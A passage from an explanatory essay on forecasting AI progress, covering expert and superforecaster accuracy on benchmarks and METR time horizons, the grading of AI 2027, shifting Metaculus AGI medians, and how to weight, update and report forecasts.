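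The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. Their results also support combining forecasts, because the participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. However, the median did not clearly beat an algorithm that just extended current trends.

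Experts have continued to underestimate benchmark scores. In late 2025, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment, so the gap was only about three problems (five solved, about two expected).

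The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

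METR had evaluated the model in March, so AI did not make eight months of progress in 18 days. But the experts' forecast was still low. Starting from 1.5 hours, the time horizon would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year at METR's slowest published doubling time (196 days) and 11 hours at its fastest (89 days). The experts had expected growth slightly below the slowest rate.

Forecasters who expect fast progress have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close to the final result on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

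#### AI 2027

*AI 2027* described the near future in enough detail for its creators to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%.

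The benchmark may have caused part of that shortfall. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore still have scored below 85%.

A forecast can be updated by dividing its predicted waiting times by the pace of progress relative to the forecast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, those times become 32 to 51 months, which gives a range of December 2027 to July 2029. AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

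The pace depends heavily on how the grader averages. The median across individual predictions was 84%, which would give May 2027 to July 2028 before any allowance for slower growth. The group preferred 65%, an average across categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The result for time horizons depends just as heavily on which curve is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical curve from the April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

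Grading a model's inputs can reveal more than grading its overall pace. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later assessment of Cotra's and Davidson's models. Both were close on spending and the price of computation, but their estimates of algorithmic improvement were about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. A tenfold improvement takes nearly nine years at 30% a year and about two years at 200%.

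### A median that keeps moving

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast future events and can revise their answers at any time. One of its most popular questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), posted by the user Anthony. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass several tests, including a Turing test, a school exam and a video game.

According to Alexander, the median began at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022. The prediction-market question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records a later median of 18 October 2025. The table lists the median from then on, using archived copies of the page and, for 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions about AGI.

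| Date of the forecast | Median | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 2.7 years |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 years |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 years |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 years |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 years |

In the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the median moved 16 months later. A median moves later when time passes without the event, so this shift alone does not show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

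The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between these dates, about 36% of it lay before 26 July 2026. Half of the remaining 64% falls before the old 68th percentile, so the passage of time alone should have moved the median to that point, in mid-2029. The actual median was about a year earlier, so other news seems to have made forecasters more optimistic. This is only a rough inference, because new people had joined and some earlier participants may not have updated their answers.

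The same thing happens in the invented pool. After ten years without the event, its median moves from 20 to 40 years after the start, even if nobody changes their mind about any method. Bayes' rule also changes the weights, making each method's new weight proportional to its old weight times the probability of what happened under that method. Under the trend method, the chance of waiting more than ten years was only 12%, so its weight falls from 33% to 6%.

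### What near-term results can test

Bayes' rule also explains why short-term accuracy may reveal little about a distant date. If two methods gave the same probability to this year's result, their relative weights stay the same, however accurate they both were. Some forecasters, for example, agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about how much benchmarks matter. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on their 2025 forecasts as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

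Short-range results are most useful when the measure is directly linked to the event being forecast. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, describes a survey of participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, who estimated when a program would beat the human world champion. One of the 43 named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named earlier years, 28 named later ones and one answered "never". People who extrapolated the improvement in chess programs got almost exactly the right date. Better chess leads directly to beating the champion, whereas a better score on a programming benchmark need not lead to 20% economic growth.

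Forecasters can still use near-term results to correct a growth rate, show that an interval was too narrow, or rule out a curve that goes to infinity on a date that has already passed. These results cannot test the later steps of a forecast, such as whether progress will slow before the threshold or whether the economy will respond as a model assumes.

### Writing the forecast down

A forecast is much easier to judge if, besides a year and a range, it defines the event and gives the probability that it will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI and reported its panel's forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the panel put the chance of this happening at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Readers can calculate an overall median of about 2057 from these figures. MIRI describes a 2011 conference survey that was less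 helpful because its published median of 2050 left out 5 of the 35 respondents, who thought human-level AI might never arrive.

A complete report of the invented forecast, with a 10% chance of "never" added to the equal-weight pool, might read as follows:

- Event: the first calendar year in which world output grows by more than 20%.
- Conditions: none, so the forecast allows for wars, recessions and restrictions on AI.
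- Method: a linear pool of a trend, a survey and an economic model, each with one third of the weight.
- Chance that the event never happens: 10%.
- 10th percentile: 4 years. 25th: 8 years. Median: 25 years. 75th: 81 years. There is no 90th percentile, because the total probability never gets above 90%.

The next part of the report changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Median | Change |
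|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | – |
| Trend's own median is 10 years, not 5 | 27 years | 2 years later |
| No chance of "never" | 20 years | 5 years earlier |
| 30% chance of "never" | 49 years | 24 years later |
| Half the weight on the trend | 14½ years | 10½ years earlier |
| Half the weight on the economic model | 44 years | 19 years later |
| No economic model | 12 years | 13 years earlier |
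| Averaging dates instead of probabilities | 38 years | 13 years later |
| Averaging log odds instead of probabilities | 21 years | 4 years earlier |

The weights and the probability assigned to "never" can each move the median by decades here, while doubling the trend's date hardly changes it. Forecasters should therefore spend more time justifying the weights and that probability than refining the trend.

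Finally, the report should name an observation that would change the forecast and give the size of the change. MIRI cites a suggestion by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, that people who disagree should decide in advance how much each will change their view if a test goes against them. In the invented case, the test could be whether world output grows by more than 5% in any of the next five years. Suppose the trend implies an 80% chance of this, the survey 20% and the economic model 5%. If growth exceeds 5% in any of those years, the trend's weight rises from 33% to 76%, and if it does not, the weight falls to 10%.
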